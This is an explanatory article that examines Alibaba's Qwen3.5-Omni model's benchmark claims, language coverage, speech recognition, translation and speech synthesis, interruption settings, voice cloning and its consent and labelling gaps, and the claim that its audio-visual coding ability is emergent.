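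The paper also has results for Plus on tests that were not in the launch report:

| Test | What the model has to do | Plus | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniVideoBench | Reason about sound and picture together | 53.8 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| Video-MME-v2 | Answer harder questions about videos | 47.9 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| LVOmniBench | Reason about long videos with sound | 53.2 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
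| StreamingBench | Follow a video as it plays | 57.1 | 80.8 | 79.9 |
| ProactiveVideoQA | Speak up at the right moment | 35.1 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| WildClawBench-MM | Complete tasks with tools and media files | 34.5 | 71.0 | 58.9 |
| SpotSoundBench | Find when a sound occurs | 64.2 | 67.2 | 39.7 |
| HumMusQA | Answer questions about music | 75.5 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| MusTBench | Locate events in music | 49.1 | 50.6 | 40.3 |

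Plus still leads Gemini 3.8 Flash on music and on finding sounds, which supports Alibaba's launch claim about music. On video reasoning, it is 11 to 23 points behind. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the newer model, so its leads don't contradict what Alibaba claimed in March.

The paper mistakenly states that the successor "ties the previous generation on OmniVChat-Bench at 89.0". The table beside that text gives Plus 52.1, close to the 53.3 that He and colleagues measured. The successor's 89.0 is far above Gemini 3.8 Flash's 65.6, but some people developed both the test and the model, and He and colleagues had already shown how much training on similar dialogues raises the score.

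Some of Plus's worst results are on recordings with several speakers. The usual measure is the diarisation error rate, the share of speaking time that a system misses, invents or assigns to the wrong person. Plus's rate was 88.1% on AliMeeting, a set of recorded meetings, and between 68.6% and 100% on three similar sets. On the set with 100%, its word error rate by speaker was also 100%, the result a system gets if it returns nothing usable. Gemini 3.8 Flash also did badly, with rates of 61% to 73%, while the successor's were 3% to 6%. Plus is therefore a poor choice for minutes that have to record who said what, though it transcribes ordinary speech well.

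Long recordings are another weakness. LAMAR-Bench has three parts, which test understanding of long recordings and of several recordings at once. Plus scored 64.1, 21.6 and 54.3 on them, and its successor scored 77.8, 62.2 and 85.3. The model can fit ten hours of sound into its context window, but it evidently can't always reason about all of it.

When generating speech in a cloned voice, Plus had error rates of about 1% on short test sentences, but 19.3% in Chinese and 4.5% in English on long passages. The successor stayed below 2% in both languages. In a test of 20 speaking styles, Plus produced the requested style 61.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the successor and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 TTS Flash. Alibaba designed the long-passage and style tests.

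### Scores that aren't independent

A score for Qwen3.5-Omni in another company's paper may simply repeat Alibaba's own figure. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (Deshmukh, Chumachenko and colleagues, 2026) compares a small open model from the chip company Nvidia with Flash. It gives Flash the same scores as Alibaba did on MMAU (80.4), VoiceBench (87.8) and DailyOmni (81.8). Flash's word error rates on LibriSpeech, a set of English audiobook recordings, are listed as 1.3% and 2.4%, which match Alibaba's 1.30% and 2.43% after rounding. Only the WorldSense score differs, at 57.8 compared with Alibaba's 57.9.

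The gaps in the tables also suggest that Nvidia copied Flash's scores from Alibaba. Nvidia's own model has a separate score for each of the nine parts of VoiceBench, but Flash has only the average that Alibaba published. Flash also has results on only two of the eight English speech recognition sets, the LibriSpeech sets in Alibaba's report. Nvidia's paper therefore doesn't confirm the launch scores.

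The independent evidence is strongest for written answers. Artificial Analysis's text results roughly match the Qwen team's, and EvaOmni is a large test of video comprehension done without Alibaba's involvement. EvaOmni and the test by Xin and colleagues grade only text, so they don't cover the voice or its speed. Neither tests transcription, translation, music or whether the model refuses dangerous requests. EvaOmni's videos are at most twelve minutes long, far short of the ten hours of audio that Alibaba advertises.

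## Which languages it understands and speaks, and how well

A Ukrainian speaker can ask Qwen3.5-Omni a question aloud and get an answer in written Ukrainian, but the model has no Ukrainian voice. "Supporting" a language can therefore mean reading and writing it, understanding it as speech, or speaking it. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* has a separate total for each:

| Ability | Total | Made up of |
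| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 201 | The same languages as Qwen3.5 |
| Speech input | 113 | 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects |
| Speech output | 36 | 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects |

The Qwen team doesn't say how accurate the model has to be before a language counts as supported.

### What the totals count

Some of the 113 listed kinds of speech input overlap. Cantonese appears three times, once as a language and twice as a dialect (Guangdong and Hong Kong). Norwegian appears twice, as Bokmål and Nynorsk, which are two ways of writing it. The list has separate entries for nine Chinese provinces and their capitals, such as Hubei and Wuhan. It omits Gujarati, although the team published a recognition score for it.

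Alibaba Cloud's programming guide divides the same total into 92 languages and 21 dialects. But the guide then lists 73 languages and 39 dialects, so the technical report's figures of 74 and 39 are more believable.

The report's abstract gives 10 languages for speech, but the introduction, the language list and the customer documentation all give 36, and the team published speech test results for all 29 of the languages. The 10 is probably left over from the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, for which Qwen lists 10 speech output languages.

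Sources also disagree about how many languages the previous model understood. The Decoder reports that speech recognition grew from 11 languages to 74. On Qwen3-Omni's download page, Qwen gives 19 speech input languages, though it names only 18. The 11 may come from confusing input with output, because Alibaba Cloud's *Speech-to-speech overview* lists 11 output languages and 8 Chinese dialects for the hosted version, Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The increase to 74 is roughly fourfold from 19 and almost sevenfold from 11.

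The new model also lost a voice. Qwen3-Omni-Flash can speak Shanghainese, but Qwen3.5-Omni can only understand it.

### Recognising speech

The broadest recognition test is Fleurs, in which native speakers read the same sentences, translated from English into 102 languages. The Qwen team used 60 of these languages. For some, it counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, as is usual for Chinese and other languages written without spaces. The average weights every language equally, so Asturian, a regional language of northern Spain, counts as much as Spanish.

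Plus had an average error rate of 6.55%, compared with 7.32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.4% for GPT-4o-Transcribe, OpenAI's specialised recognition model. Flash had a much higher error rate of 10.75%, about the same as the 10.5% for Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

Plus made fewer recognition errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 languages, tied in Belarusian and made more in 17, including English, Arabic and Hindi. If the tie counts as a win, the total is 43, which matches the number of single-language recognition results among the 215 results Alibaba advertised. In two of those languages, Chinese and Urdu, GPT-4o-Transcribe beat both models. Without Tajik, Asturian and Bengali, Plus's average lead over Gemini would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.4.

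Error rates varied much more between languages than between the two models. Plus got fewer than 5% of words or characters wrong in 31 languages, and did best in Italian (0.8%). It got at least 10% wrong in 16 languages, including Arabic (11.7%), Hebrew (12.5%), Bengali (16.2%) and Malayalam (18.8%). Flash often did far worse than Plus in less common languages. Its error rate in Tajik was 41.1%, compared with 10.0% for Plus.

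Users should expect more errors in conversation, as with Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, because Fleurs readers speak clearly and don't interrupt each other.

Plus has its largest leads over Gemini in Chinese:

| Test | Recordings | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Voice, Cantonese | Sentences read by volunteers | 13.40 | 1.95 | 3.45 |
| Common Voice, Mandarin | The same | 8.59 | 3.46 | 4.25 |
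| Common Voice, Taiwanese Mandarin | The same | 6.78 | 2.27 | 2.68 |
| KeSpeech | Mandarin and eight of its subdialects | 23.67 | 3.46 | 4.47 |
| WenetSpeech | Chinese internet audio / meetings | 11.53 / 14.21 | 4.30 / 5.84 | 4.41 / 5.51 |
| Opencpop | Chinese songs | 6.83 | 1.49 | 1.11 |
| Common Voice, English | Sentences read by volunteers | 8.73 | 4.83 | 5.90 |
| LibriSpeech | English audiobooks, easier / harder | 3.36 / 4.41 | 1.11 / 2.23 | 1.30 / 2.43 |

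All figures are error rates in percent, so lower is better.

Plus's lead over Gemini depends heavily on the recordings. The Decoder gives the Cantonese error rates, 1.95% for Plus and 13.40% for Gemini, straight after the Fleurs averages without saying that they come from a different test. On Fleurs, the Cantonese rates are 2.2% and 6.3%, so Plus leads by about 4 points instead of 11. In English, Gemini makes three times as many errors as Plus on the easier LibriSpeech recordings but fewer on Fleurs, where its error rate is 2.7% against Plus's 3.2%.

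Familiarity with the tests could explain some of this. LibriSpeech, Common Voice, WenetSpeech and KeSpeech all come with public training recordings, and a model trained on them learns the style of the recordings and transcripts. The Qwen team doesn't say whether it used them. Formatting also matters, since a model that writes "20" where the correct transcript has "twenty" gets an error unless the testers convert one to the other. The team says it converted transcripts to simplified Chinese characters for one singing test, but doesn't describe its rules for the other tests.

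Neither explanation is likely to account for the whole Cantonese lead, which appears in two separate recognition tests. The only test for the Mandarin subdialects is KeSpeech. A 20-point gap on that test probably reflects a real advantage, but a test with unfamiliar recordings could show a much smaller gap.

### Supported languages with no published score

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no recognition score for 15 of the 74 languages the model accepts as speech input: Basque, Esperanto, Georgian, Interlingua, Lingala, Lithuanian, Maltese, Maori, Mongolian, Norwegian Nynorsk, Oriya, Serbian, Tamil, Telugu and Uyghur. A footnote names Tamil among the languages in the translation test, but the translation tables have no row for it.

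Fleurs has recordings in ten of these fifteen languages, so the team could have tested those ten. The team calls its selection the "top 60" without explaining the ranking. The ranking can't be by number of speakers, because it includes Asturian but not Tamil or Telugu, which have tens of millions of speakers each. If the team chose the languages that the model recognises best, the model probably recognises the omitted ones less well than the published average.

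There is even less evidence of how well the model handles dialects. KeSpeech gives one combined score for Mandarin and its subdialects. Of the 39 dialects, only Cantonese and Taiwanese Mandarin have their own scores. The seven dialects the model can speak have no published speech scores.

### Translating speech

The team also used Fleurs to test translation from speech to text. It scored the results with BLEU, which compares a translation with one written by a person:

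BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the model's translation that also occur in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. B lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the human one, and is otherwise 1. If 70% of the single words match, along with 45% of the pairs, 30% of the triples and 20% of the four-word sequences, the score is 37, which is also Plus's average for translation into English. A good translation can score low if it uses different words from the human one.

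| Direction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From English | 31.8 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| From Chinese | 19.6 | 21.4 | 18.1 |
| Into English | 37.4 | 37.0 | 33.5 |
| Into Chinese | 39.4 | 38.9 | 35.7 |
| Overall | 32.1 | 32.8 | 29.4 |

The Qwen team writes that its model "consistently outperforms" Gemini in translation and recognition. This is wrong for translation, because Gemini is slightly ahead in two of the four directions, into English and into Chinese. Those are the directions the team names when it describes the test. Qwen3.5-Omni's overall advantage comes from translation out of English and Chinese.

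In those outward directions, the model listens to English or Chinese, which it recognises well, and writes in another language. In the inward directions it has to understand the other language, and there Plus is often weaker with less widely used ones:

| Language | Recognition errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Recognition errors, Plus (%) | BLEU into English, Gemini 3.1 Pro | BLEU into English, Plus |
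| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 9.9 | 9.4 | 42.6 | 35.0 |
| Gujarati | 14.8 | 13.9 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| Kannada | 16.3 | 16.0 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| Punjabi | 14.4 | 13.7 | 38.3 | 33.0 |

In all four languages, Plus transcribes speech slightly more accurately than Gemini but translates it clearly worse. It apparently recognizes the words but has more trouble with their meaning. A low transcription error rate in a language is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer questions well in that language. In widely used languages such as Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Japanese, Plus is better than Gemini at both transcription and translation.

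### Speaking

The Qwen team scores generated speech by the word error rate of its transcript. For cloned voices, the team also measures speaker similarity. A separate network converts the original voice sample and the generated speech into vectors, a and b, that represent the sound of the voice, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The score depends on which features of a voice the network encodes, and doesn't show whether a friend of the speaker would be fooled. The team has published no listening tests with people.

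The team claims the lowest word error rate in 22 of 29 languages, "outperforming the comparison systems by a clear margin in most cases". That total combines two tests with different opponents. A third test covers all 29 languages, but with fixed voices instead of cloned ones:

| Test | Languages | Compared with | Plus has the fewest errors in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned voices, public test | 20 | MiniMax, ElevenLabs | 13 |
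| Cloned voices, the team's own test | 9 | Human recordings | 9 |
| Fixed voices | 29 | ElevenLabs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-Audio, MiniMax | 10 |

Plus beat other companies' cloned voices in 13 of 20 languages. That is still a good result, especially since the test comes from MiniMax, a Chinese competitor. Plus's average error rate was 1.87%, compared with 2.52% for MiniMax. ElevenLabs was close to Plus in several European languages but had error rates above 73% in Thai and Vietnamese. Plus also had the highest speaker similarity in 15 of the 20 languages.

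For the other nine languages in which Plus won, the team compared it only with people reading the sentences, not with competing systems. The fixed-voice test does include competitors in those languages, and Plus came first in only two of them, Tagalog and Persian. In Danish, its error rate of 7.2% was the highest of the five systems. Across all the languages in that test, Plus still led in more than any other system, with 10 to ElevenLabs's 8, though its lead in Chinese was only 0.785% to 0.786%. Each company had just one voice in the test, so a different choice of voice could change the ranking.

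On seed-hard, a set of sentences that are difficult to read aloud, Plus had an error rate of 6.24%, compared with 8.19% for GPT-Audio, 8.62% for MiniMax and 27.70% for ElevenLabs, according to launch figures given by The Decoder.

Plus can also speak one language in a voice cloned from a sample in another. The team tested 12 combinations of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, comparing Plus only with other Alibaba models. It claims Plus had the lowest error rate in 10, but its table shows 11, all except Japanese to Chinese. For Chinese to Korean, the team highlights a 72% reduction in errors, from 14.4% with the speech model CosyVoice 3 to 4.03% with Plus. The previous Omni model, Qwen3-Omni, was already at 5.13%, so the reduction from that model is about 21%.

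### Why a synthetic voice can beat a human recording

In Hebrew, Plus's cloned voice had an error rate of 7.86%, compared with 16.18% for the human recordings. The error rate includes the recognition model's mistakes, and people can be harder to transcribe than a synthetic voice, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model reads Hebrew better than Hebrew speakers do.

Suppose a person reads 100 words correctly in a room with some background noise, and the recognition model transcribes 16 of them incorrectly. The person's error rate is 16%. A synthetic voice then reads the same text at an even pace with no background noise, but gets three words wrong. The recognition model transcribes those three mistakes as spoken and gets five other words wrong, so the synthetic voice's error rate is 8%, lower than the person's even though it made more reading mistakes.

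The recognition model in the nine-language test was a version of GPT-4o-Transcribe, which has trouble with Hebrew. Its error rate on the human recordings in the main Fleurs test was 19.4% in Hebrew and 5.2% in Swedish. The human recordings in the speech test had similar error rates, 16.2% in Hebrew and 4.8% in Swedish. The recognition model therefore probably caused most of the errors measured on the human recordings in Hebrew.

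The measure can also miss real mistakes. Hebrew writing usually leaves out most vowels, so *sefer* (book) and *sapar* (barber) have the same three letters. If the voice says one instead of the other, the transcript can still match the script.

Comparisons between synthetic voices are more informative, as long as the voices read the same sentences and the same model transcribes them. In the fixed-voice test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's Hebrew speech was clearly easier to transcribe than Plus's, with an error rate of 4.5% against 7.7%. Both rates were well below the rate for the human recordings.

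## Interruptions, voice control and voice cloning in live conversation

In a live conversation, the software has to determine when the user has finished speaking and whether a new sound should interrupt the assistant's reply. The simplest method for both is voice activity detection (VAD), which identifies speech by its acoustic features, regardless of what is being said.

Semantic interruption takes into account the meaning of what the model hears. In the launch version of *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*, Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, Alibaba promised that filler sounds and meaningless background noise would no longer interrupt the model. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* attributes this to "native turn-taking intent recognition", which suggests that the model itself, not a separate detector, determines what counts as an interruption.

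OpenAI uses a similar name for a narrower feature. The semantic mode described in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* estimates from the user's words whether they have finished speaking. For example, someone who says "My boiler is making a…" and pauses for a second clearly hasn't finished. Alibaba's version also filters out sounds that don't call for a reply.

Alibaba's live API works in turns. The server collects sound in a buffer, converts it into a user message when the speech ends, and then generates a reply. It keeps listening during the reply, so the user can interrupt, but the model responds to the interruption in a new turn. This is not full-duplex speech, in which both sides can talk at once and the system can change what it is saying as it listens. MiniCPM-o 4.5, a small open model that works in one-second chunks, comes closer to full duplex because it takes in new sound and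 pictures while it speaks.

### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant is explaining to the tenant how to shut down the boiler, and the tenant says "mm-hm", which normally means "go on". Acoustic detection is likely to treat the sound as speech and stop the explanation, while semantic detection should ignore it. But if the assistant has just asked "Is the gas off?", the same sound means yes and needs a response, and only that question distinguishes the two cases.

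If the tenant coughs before asking a real question, acoustic detection may stop the reply at the cough. If the tenant then hesitates for about a second, the assistant may respond to the cough before the tenant asks the question. Semantic detection should ignore the cough and stop the reply for the question, but it needs a few words to recognise a question, so the assistant will probably talk over the start of it.

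Television speech is harder to filter out than meaningless noise because a newsreader's sentences are fluent and meaningful. The software has to recognize that the speech isn't addressed to the assistant, as it does when the tenant turns to talk to a plumber. Qwen3.5-Omni did badly at this in the later tests of when to stay silent. Those tests used finished clips, not the live detector, but they are a reason to expect semantic interruption to handle coughs and "mm-hm" better than other people's conversations.

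The assistant's own voice can also interrupt it if the microphone picks up the loudspeaker. In *Python SDK*, a guide to the live models, Alibaba Cloud advised developers two weeks before the launch to use headphones for this reason.

### The settings that control interruptions

Semantic detection is off unless the developer turns it on. These are the main settings in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime client events*, as of November 2026:

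| Setting | What it controls | Default | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `type` | Whether detection is acoustic (`server_vad`) or semantic (`semantic_vad`) | `server_vad` | One of the two |
| `threshold` | How clear and loud a sound must be to count as speech | 0.5 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| `silence_duration_ms` | How long the user must be silent before the model replies | 800 ms | 200 to 6,000 ms |
| `idle_timeout_ms` | How long the user can stay silent after a reply before the model speaks up again | None given | 5,000 to 30,000 ms |

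A high threshold helps in a noisy room but may cause the assistant to miss a quiet speaker. The idle timeout works only with acoustic detection, so an assistant that ignores "mm-hm" can't use this setting to prompt a silent user. Developers can also turn detection off and have the user press a button to talk, which avoids all the hard cases above.

Alibaba Cloud advertised semantic interruption in its launch guide, but told developers in a sample code comment that the detector type must be `server_vad`. The same comment appears in the February version of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*, written for the previous model, so it may be a leftover. Developers who copied the launch sample probably got the acoustic detector and may have concluded that the new feature didn't work. By May, Qwen Cloud's *Realtime Python SDK* listed the semantic mode for Qwen3.5-Omni.

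The successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, has a third mode, for customer service. According to Alibaba Cloud, it lets users interrupt more readily than the ordinary semantic mode but still filters out meaningless sounds. This suggests that semantic detection can also miss interruptions the user intended. The settings guide gives no error rates for any of the modes.

The silence setting adds directly to the user's wait. The Chinese technology site Zhidx talked to the model in Minnan, a dialect group of southern China, and got replies in one to two seconds. That is plausible with the default settings, since 0.8 seconds of silence plus the roughly one second Alibaba measured for the successor's API is about 1.8 seconds. A single conversation is weak evidence of quality, but there are no published speech scores for Minnan.

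### Changing the voice by asking

Users can tell the model to "speak faster", "speak louder" or "speak cheerfully" during a conversation. Developers choose the starting voice from 55 presets, eight of them for particular dialects, or supply a cloned voice.

Older speech systems often represent a voice with a speaker embedding, a single vector that summarises how a person sounds. The similarity scores for cloned voices come from comparing these vectors. An embedding has the same length whether the sample lasts three seconds or a minute. It can capture lasting features such as timbre but tends to lose changes within a sentence, such as a pause or a rise in pitch. It also offers no natural way to include an instruction like "sound more cheerful".

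Qwen3.5-Omni clones a voice through the Talker's system prompt, which can hold a written description and the voice sample itself, encoded as a sequence of speech codes. At 12.5 frames a second, a 15-second sample gives about 188 frames. If each frame has 16 codes, as in Qwen3-TTS, the prompt contains about 3,000 codes in their original order, including those for pauses and changes of pitch. The Talker can then continue in that voice, much as a language model continues a text in the style of its opening. This is called zero-shot cloning because the model needs no training on the new voice.

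A request made mid-conversation probably works differently. The Talker also uses the conversation so far, so once the tenant has said "speak faster", the request is part of the context for later replies. Plus scored low in Alibaba's later test of speaking styles, so the control is far from perfect.

### Cloning a voice

The customer first uploads a recording and receives a name for the new voice, then uses that name in place of a preset. The requirements in Alibaba Cloud's *声音复刻API参考* (Voice cloning API reference) are modest:

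- The recording should last 10 to 20 seconds and can't exceed 60.
- At least 3 seconds must be continuous, clear speech, and no pause may exceed 2 seconds.
- The file must be mono, under 10 megabytes, and have at least 24,000 measurements a second.
- Music, singing, noise and other voices should be absent.

According to the guide's recording tips, a bedroom is good enough if the windows are shut, the curtains are drawn and the fan is off. Alibaba Cloud refers to a "talker system instruct mode" for Qwen3.5-Omni in its *Voice cloning HTTP API reference*, so the paid service apparently uses the Talker's system prompt too.

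Voice cloning works with Plus and Flash, both in live conversation and with uploaded files, and is available from Beijing and Singapore. Alibaba Cloud doesn't list Light as supporting it. Each cloned voice works only with the model the customer named when creating it, so a voice made for live Plus won't work with live Flash.

The sample can be in any of the 29 languages that the model speaks or in one of ten Chinese dialects. The model speaks seven dialects, but only three of them, from Sichuan, Shaanxi and Tianjin, are among the ten listed for samples. Minnan and Cantonese are not on that list.

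An account can hold 1,000 cloned voices, and Alibaba Cloud deletes any that go unused for a year. Each voice costs 0.01 yuan to create, so filling the quota costs 10 yuan, which is too little to deter someone who wants to impersonate many people.

### Consent and labels

Alibaba Cloud makes customers responsible for having the right to use any voice they clone, but no setting for creating a voice requires proof of the speaker's identity or consent. Cloning automatically fails if the sample contains sensitive or illegal words, including political, pornographic or violent content. Customers can also submit a transcript, in which case the server rejects the recording if it differs too much from the text.

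The transcript check only catches mismatched files, because the customer supplies both the recording and the optional transcript. Alibaba could make the check part of a consent procedure by issuing a random sentence, such as "I agree to the cloning of my voice, code 4172", and accepting only a recording of it. An impersonator with clips from a podcast wouldn't have a recording of that sentence, though they could try to generate one with another cloning tool.

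Alibaba Cloud's service terms are stricter for free trials. Trial users must upload only their own voice, a rule that still relies on the user's promise, and recordings of third parties and minors are banned. Users may not share the results or remove labels that mark content as AI-generated. Alibaba Cloud promises to delete the original recording once cloning is complete.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* presents voice cloning as one of the model's new abilities. It doesn't mention consent, impersonation or watermarks there or where it explains how the Talker clones a voice. The abstract and introduction cite 215 winning results, none of them from a test of safety or misuse.

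The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required two kinds of label on synthetic speech since 1 September 2025. Explicit labels are ones people can notice. For audio, they can be a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound in the recording, or a prominent notice on the screen. A national standard sets the exact formats, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Implicit labels are information in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code. The regulator encourages watermarks in the content itself but doesn't require them.

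Voice assistants come under these rules, since Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) lists both "smart dialogue" and voice synthesis among the services that need explicit labels. The standard also counts companies that offer generation through programmable interfaces (APIs) as providers, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

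The labelling rules have two gaps that matter for cloned voices. A provider may supply audio without an explicit label if the customer asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling in a user agreement. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't warn the listener. An on-screen notice also satisfies the rule for audio, but someone who hears the cloned voice over the telephone won't see it.

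Metadata is also hard to attach to live speech. By default, the live API returns raw audio without a file header, so there is nowhere to put the metadata. The customer's software would have to add it when saving the conversation as a file. An inaudible watermark could avoid this problem, but Alibaba Cloud lists no labelling or watermark option among the live settings. For voices from MiniMax, whose models it also sells, Alibaba Cloud offers a rhythmic marker, off by default, at the end of the demo recording.

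Alibaba may add watermarks without giving customers a setting for them. In *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC*, Alibaba Cloud describes a system of detection, watermarking and verification that it has used in Qwen and other products. But the setup instructions involve its image moderation service, so they don't establish that Qwen3.5-Omni's speech is watermarked.

The labelling measures don't require the speaker's consent. China's older Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, require services that edit voices to prompt their users to inform the person whose voice is being edited and obtain their separate consent. This again relies on the user to comply.

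### Web search and function calling

Plus and Flash can both search the web and call functions in live sessions, which the previous model couldn't:

| Ability | Qwen3-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni Plus and Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search, live | No | Yes |
| Function calling, live | No | Yes |
| Web search, uploaded files | No | Yes |
| Function calling, uploaded files | Yes | Beijing only, with text replies |

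Alibaba Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about whether Qwen3.5-Omni supports function calling in live conversation. A table in its overview of speech models marks the feature as supported, but the text above the table recommends only newer models for it. The sample code in the settings guide is evidence for the table, because it configures the live Flash model with a weather function.

For a web search, the developer turns on one setting, which is off by default, and the model determines when a question needs a search. The service runs the search and can return a list of sources. For a function call, the developer describes each available function in advance. If the tenant asks whether a plumber can come tomorrow, the model returns the name of a booking function and the date. The developer's own program looks up the appointments, sends back the result and asks the model to continue.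 The tenant hears the answer only after these steps.

A live session can't have built-in web search and function calling turned on at the same time. If an assistant needed to book a plumber and also look up a fault code online, the developer would have to provide their own search function.

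## Writing code from speech and video, and whether the ability was emergent

Qwen3.5-Omni can also write software from requests made through speech and video instead of typed text. The Qwen team calls this "audio-visual vibe coding". Vibe coding is an informal name for telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and accepting the code it writes largely unread.

The Decoder describes a demonstration in which Plus built a working snake game from a spoken description and a video clip. Snake is a common programming exercise with plenty of public code, so the model may have needed little more than the word "snake". Another demonstration turned a filmed sketch into a web page. Memorized code helps less there, because the layout exists only in the sketch. Zhidx had the model rebuild a social media site and judged that it had reproduced about 80% of the original. That figure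 is a reviewer's impression, and a page can look much like the original even if many of its buttons don't work.

### Captions that read like a script

The model can also turn a video into something close to a screenplay. It divides the video into scenes, gives each a start and end time, and describes the characters, dialogue, camera cuts and sound effects. In one launch demonstration, it did this with a three-minute documentary about lions. In another, it made a table of the violent scenes in video game footage, with times and risk levels, as a content moderator might.

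Users can specify what the caption should contain and how to arrange it, but Plus often misses part of a detailed request. *Qwen3.8-Omni* reports Plus's results on OmniCap-IF, which tests how well captions follow instructions. Plus appears to have met 72.1% of the individual requirements, but all the requirements in only 14.1% of requests. Its successor scored 80.6% and 28.2%.

Plus's Omni-Cloze score suggests that it is good at including detail in captions, but given its later test results, the times and speaker names in them need checking.

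Captioning is closely related to coding from video, because a precise written account of what someone said and pointed at while asking for a program is most of what a programmer would need to write it.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* calls audio-visual coding "an emergent capability" but doesn't define the term. In AI research, "emergent" usually means either that the model wasn't directly trained for the ability or that larger models have it and smaller ones don't. An ability can be emergent in only one of these senses, since a small model could also learn something it wasn't directly trained to do, and a trained ability could still appear only in large models.

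*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, popularized the sense of "emergent" that depends on a model's size. It collected tasks, such as basic arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. If an answer counts only when every part of it is correct, steady improvement in the parts can look like a sudden jump.

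The same could happen with a snake game. Suppose the game has ten parts, such as steering, growth and collisions, and works only if the model gets all ten right. If the model gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the game works about 3% of the time. At 95% per part, it works about 60% of the time. Someone who checked only whether the game worked would see the ability appear suddenly, although the model's coding had improved gradually.

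Later research partly supported the original idea. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting ordinary text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives credit for gradual progress. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all.

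### Alibaba's argument

The Qwen team doesn't set out its reasoning step by step. Put together from the technical report and The Decoder's account, the argument is roughly this:

1. Plus can write working programs from spoken and filmed instructions.
2. The team did not train it specifically to do this.
3. The team did train it on text, images, sound and video together, on a much larger scale than before.
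4. The ability therefore emerged from that larger-scale joint training.

The demonstrations show that the model can sometimes write code from speech and video, but not how often it fails. The evidence that the team did not train it to do this is weaker. The technical report calls the ability emergent but never says that the training data lacked such examples. The phrase "wasn't specifically trained" is The Decoder's paraphrase of the team.

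Even if that statement is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the scale of joint training wasn't the only thing that changed. Compared with Qwen3-Omni, Qwen3.5-Omni also had a different and much larger starting model, new post-training and several times more video with sound, any of which could have produced the ability.

The main objection to calling the ability emergent is that the model may simply be combining skills it already had. It began as Qwen3.5, which could code, and then learned from examples written by coding specialists. On typed problems, it scores 65.6 on LiveCodeBench v6, close to Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct's 67.1.

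Qwen3.5 models could also write code from video without any training on sound. In *Video2Code*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models screen recordings of people using web pages and asked for working copies. An AI system then repeated the same clicks, typing and scrolling on each copy and checked whether the page responded correctly. On 85 real web pages, Qwen3.5-122B, a smaller relative of the model that Plus appears to come from, scored 78.0 out of 100 for appearance and 43.2 for function. The older Qwen3-VL scored 71.8 and 35.3. Both models used a thinking mode, which Plus lacks, but the results show that turning video into code was not new to Alibaba's models in March 2026.

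The team trained the model on paired spoken and written questions. If any of those questions asked for code, the team trained it directly to code from speech. Even if none did, the training was meant to let the model use skills learned from text when given audio.

Defenders of the emergence claim can reasonably reply that nobody trained the model to combine its skills. A model that has two skills can't always use them together, as the weaker answers to spoken questions during training showed. When a user points at a picture and says "make this one bigger", the model also has to transcribe the words, match "this" to what was on the screen at that moment, and change the right line of code.

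But the reply supports only the weaker sense of emergence, in which an ability appears without direct training, and gives no reason to think that smaller models lack the ability. The reply also depends on what was in the training data. Narrated programming lessons are common on video websites, and they show the screen, the spoken explanation and the finished code together. If the training videos included many of these lessons, the model had often seen all three together, even though nobody chose the videos to teach it this ability.

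The technical report gives none of the evidence needed to decide whether the ability was emergent. It has no benchmark score for audio-visual coding and doesn't compare models of different sizes on that task, although the team had at least Plus and Flash available. It also doesn't describe any search of the training data for similar examples.

Benchmarks for the video part of the ability, though apparently not the spoken part, would have been easy to find. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of rebuilding animated web pages, lists three other tests that take video as input, with between 113 and 1,069 examples each. One of them, WebVR, came out in March 2026, the month before the technical report.

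### A later test with narrated screen recordings

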